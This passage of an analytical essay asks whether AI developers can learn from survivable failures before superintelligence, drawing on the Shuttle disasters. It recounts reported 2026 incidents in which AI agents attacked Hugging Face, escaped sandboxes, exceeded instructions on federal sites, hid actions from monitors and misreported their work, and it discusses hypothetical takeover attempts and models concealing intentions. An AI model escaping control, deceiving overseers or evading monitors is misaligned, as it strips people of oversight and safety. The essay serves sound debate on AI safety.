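The managers had ignored the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, but NASA officials argued that a spacecraft with people on board was bound to be more reliable. NASA had also received useful feedback from the Shuttle itself before a seal failed on Challenger's last launch, but officials took it as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed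 "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they did not understand what was happening.

More careful analysis would have helped, but not enough. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, describe a calculation that used everything NASA had learned in 30 years of flights and put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time, mainly because analysts would have missed or underrated the dangers that later destroyed the two Shuttles.

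If the risk was 1 in 12 on each of the 24 flights before that one, NASA had only about a 1 in 8 chance of completing them all safely. Even so, by the 3/*n* rule, 24 flights without a loss show only that the risk per flight was probably below 1 in 8.

Flying the Shuttle did not make it steadily safer either. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after the disasters had made the main dangers clear. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk of losing the crew once rose by about 80 per cent because, to stop using Freon, NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, and more debris began to hit the Shuttle.

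These findings favour the defenders, though they do not show that advance analysis is worthless. An estimate that is too low by a factor of five is still informative. A regulator could allow for such errors by requiring the calculated risk to be, say, a tenth of the risk it will accept. Benjamin and colleagues drew on the records of rockets, reactors and aircraft to work out such margins. Nobody has a comparable record from which to choose a margin for superintelligence.

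Their data also include an example that helps the critics. The American Thor rocket failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers then developed the Delta rocket from it, replacing the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that by Delta's first flight, almost all of the remaining risk came from dangers the engineers already knew about. So experience with one machine can remove most of the surprises from the next, but Delta's first launch, in May 1960, still failed.

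### Learning from weaker systems

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks today's AI systems can teach developers a great deal about later ones, much as Thor did for Delta. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already make small models go wrong in the ways people fear, try to understand a model's internal workings and see how far their understanding falls short, and study deception before it becomes dangerous.

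Christiano also doubts that there will be one enormous leap in ability. Developers can keep training their systems as ability gradually increases, so methods that work on a weak system need not carry over directly to a vastly stronger one. Training rewards impressive work, which selects against systems that conceal what they can do, so people should see a slightly weaker version of a dangerous ability before the dangerous one. He also expects AI systems to be helping with safety research by then.

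However, he concedes that people usually solve technical problems because their failures force them to. A company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so nothing will force it to find a solution before it is too late. He concludes that the first critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but less so for scientists. The Shuttle's seals illustrate this, because the organisation launched even though the physical evidence was there.

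Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, continues the story of Bob in a discussion of his *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He says there would be many generations of Bobs, who might run a town, then a province and then a country. For everyone to be surprised at the end, all the earlier Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak finds this very unlikely. He thinks that if things go badly, it will be because people had many chances and missed them all.

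One commenter replies that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures people can observe and learn from and a failure that kills them. At some point people cross that gap, and their methods have to work on both sides. Another commenter describes how the gap could be wide. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions once they reach some level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the systems that are bad at hiding their intentions, and would have to hope that what they learned applied to the others.

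That would also require the systems in between to wait. A system that expected its developers to replace it might attempt a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success, because it would never get a better chance. Most such attempts would fail and alert people to the danger. There might be no warning if each generation were willing to let a later one take over, which is why Barak thinks researchers need to study whether models feel any affinity for one another. Gradual progress therefore makes a warning more likely but does not guarantee one, and a fix that works on the system that gave the warning may not work on its successors.

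Ball's argument that safety researchers must build at least large parts of a superintelligence depends on the same kind of learning. Feynman explains that engineers usually develop an aircraft engine by testing the materials, then the components and finally the whole engine, so they find most faults while they are still cheap to fix. NASA put the Shuttle's main engine together all at once, with relatively little study of the parts, and then struggled to trace its many faults. A large AI model is more like the Shuttle engine, because developers train it as a whole rather than designing its parts separately. They can, however, build a smaller complete model first.

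So Ball is right that a ban on all work towards superintelligence would also prevent people from learning about it. But his argument includes no stopping point. Tegmark told him that developers were closer to working out how to build superintelligence than how to control it. If so, each new model brings them nearer to the first critical try faster than it prepares them for it. A rule would meet much of Ball's point if it let developers build models up to a stated level of ability, and go further only once they had explained the failures they found on the way.

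### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have decades to adjust. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from their use. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Dangerous uses spread even more slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely release them onto the roads to learn.

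One of their examples shows why testing a tool can't replace using it. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This is sensible advice for companies that want to use AI in medicine or transport. It helps less with the first critical try, because they think most of the risk comes from using AI rather than developing it. Slow adoption by hospitals does not slow a system down inside the laboratory. The Hugging Face attack happened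 during a test, and the model that got onto the internet in September 2026 was a research model.

They also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and do not try to describe what comes after the advanced AI they discuss. Readers who think a system could one day take control will find little in the essay about how to prepare for that.

### Whether self-improvement would run away

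There may be much less time for useful feedback if AI systems take over improving AI. In the debate Shapira hosted, Ball said that people had used iron, energy and computers to improve those same technologies without progress accelerating out of control. Tegmark answered that humans had always set the pace. He thinks machines that thought a hundred times faster than people and copied knowledge instantly might make more progress in a month than people would in a thousand years.

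A simple calculation shows how much depends on the work left to people. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research *s* times as fast and the rest goes at its old pace. The research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

*1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].*

If programming is 40 per cent of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Making the programming instantaneous would raise that only to 1.7. If AI did 90 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, research would go about nine times as fast. If AI did all of the work at that pace, research would go a hundred times as fast.

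Ball is therefore right about the past, because miners and smiths still had to do their own thinking when iron improved. Tegmark's prediction depends on *f* getting very close to 1. It might not, even if no people are involved, because experiments take computing time and some have to be done in the physical world.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research has not accelerated out of control. Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of research. This is compatible with a great deal of automation, since by the formula AI could do almost half of the work instantly without doubling the pace. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, that level meant roughly as much help as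 giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which would still leave people involved in the research.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, and so far it has. But a runaway process could look the same at this stage, because under the formula most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last part of the work.

A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, argues that the world would be crucially different if AI systems about as good as humans existed for several years before far better ones. People would then have time to study them and put them to work. Christiano similarly expects AI to speed up safety research along with everything else. But some of the response to a failure depends on people, who have to investigate, argue and change the rules. After Challenger, NASA did not launch another Shuttle for 32 months.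 If AI research were going ten times as fast as now, developers who kept working during a 32-month investigation would make as much progress as they would in nearly 27 years at today's rate.

### The incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 were an early test of whether AI companies learn from survivable failures. OpenAI halted development of its models twice in three months, first after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

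OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its agents had also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers released a corrected version.

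Barak and Ball can fairly claim this as an example of what they expect. The systems failed while people could still stop them, the company found some of the causes, and other users of the software benefited.

Defenders can point out that whatever OpenAI changed after July did not prevent the escape in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

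OpenAI also found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out harder routes, which a more capable model would find easier to exploit. Feynman's point about the seals applies here too. OpenAI did not design its sandboxes to let agents out occasionally, so an escape that does little damage is a sign that its engineers do not fully understand the system. It does not prove that the other safeguards are strong enough.

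The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly mixed. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. Despite these expectations, OpenAI acted on feedback from its own tests and cancelled the model because it had exceeded its authority and misreported its work.

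On 17 November, less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

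Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible but not certain, because evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The more serious problem is that these tests are becoming harder to interpret, and OpenAI needs them to find out whether its repairs have worked.

So feedback did change what OpenAI built and released in 2026, but it did not give the company much time. The 11-day pause was very short compared with NASA's 32 months, although the comparison is harsh because seven people died on Challenger. Competition discourages long pauses. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, but President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI released its new model days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public for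 the first time. These events seem to support Christiano's worry about institutions more than the claim that nobody can learn from weaker systems.

It is harder to say how much of what OpenAI learned would apply to a system that could take control. A repaired flaw stays repaired no matter which model is running. Better logs and tighter permissions should also help against stronger systems, at least for a while. But in each of these incidents people were able to find out what had happened and stop it, so none of the incidents tested the methods against a system that could prevent people from doing so.

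### Evidence that would favour each side

Barak asked his critics what evidence from current AI would change their expectations. One commenter said either of two results would make them more hopeful, though probably not enough to change their overall view. The first was models that almost never failed alignment tests on tasks within their ability, and never deleted whole codebases or lied in their written reasoning. The second was a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019.

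The first request is demanding but reasonable. Companies say they can control such failures, and if they cannot do so in today's easier cases, people have little reason to trust them with harder ones. Understanding GPT-2 Small would be an impressive scientific achievement, but it might reveal little about a model thousands of times larger.

Successful predictions would be better evidence for Christiano and Barak. Researchers could study one generation of models, publish a forecast of how the next will fail, then check it. If such forecasts held up over several generations, including some large jumps in ability, we would have good reason to think that lessons carry over from one generation to the next. Christiano and Barak's case would also be stronger if serious incidents per hour of work became rarer as agents grew more capable, provided that monitors remained as good at detecting them.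 Evidence that research was speeding up slowly enough for investigators to keep pace would help too.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have the stronger argument if repairs that worked on one generation of models kept failing on the next, or if companies learned of serious faults mainly from accidents that their tests had not predicted. Their case would also be stronger if AI research became several times faster, unless safety research and the people who act on it sped up as well. A single model that had concealed a dangerous ability through months of testing would be stronger evidence than many clumsy escapes.

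Good results could lower the estimated risk of the first critical try but not remove it, because nobody would yet have tried the last step. Developers would learn more from good or bad results if they decided beforehand which failures would make them stop. The Shuttle programme shows how easily people can loosen such a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, NASA began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman noted that no engine had ever failed by that definition.
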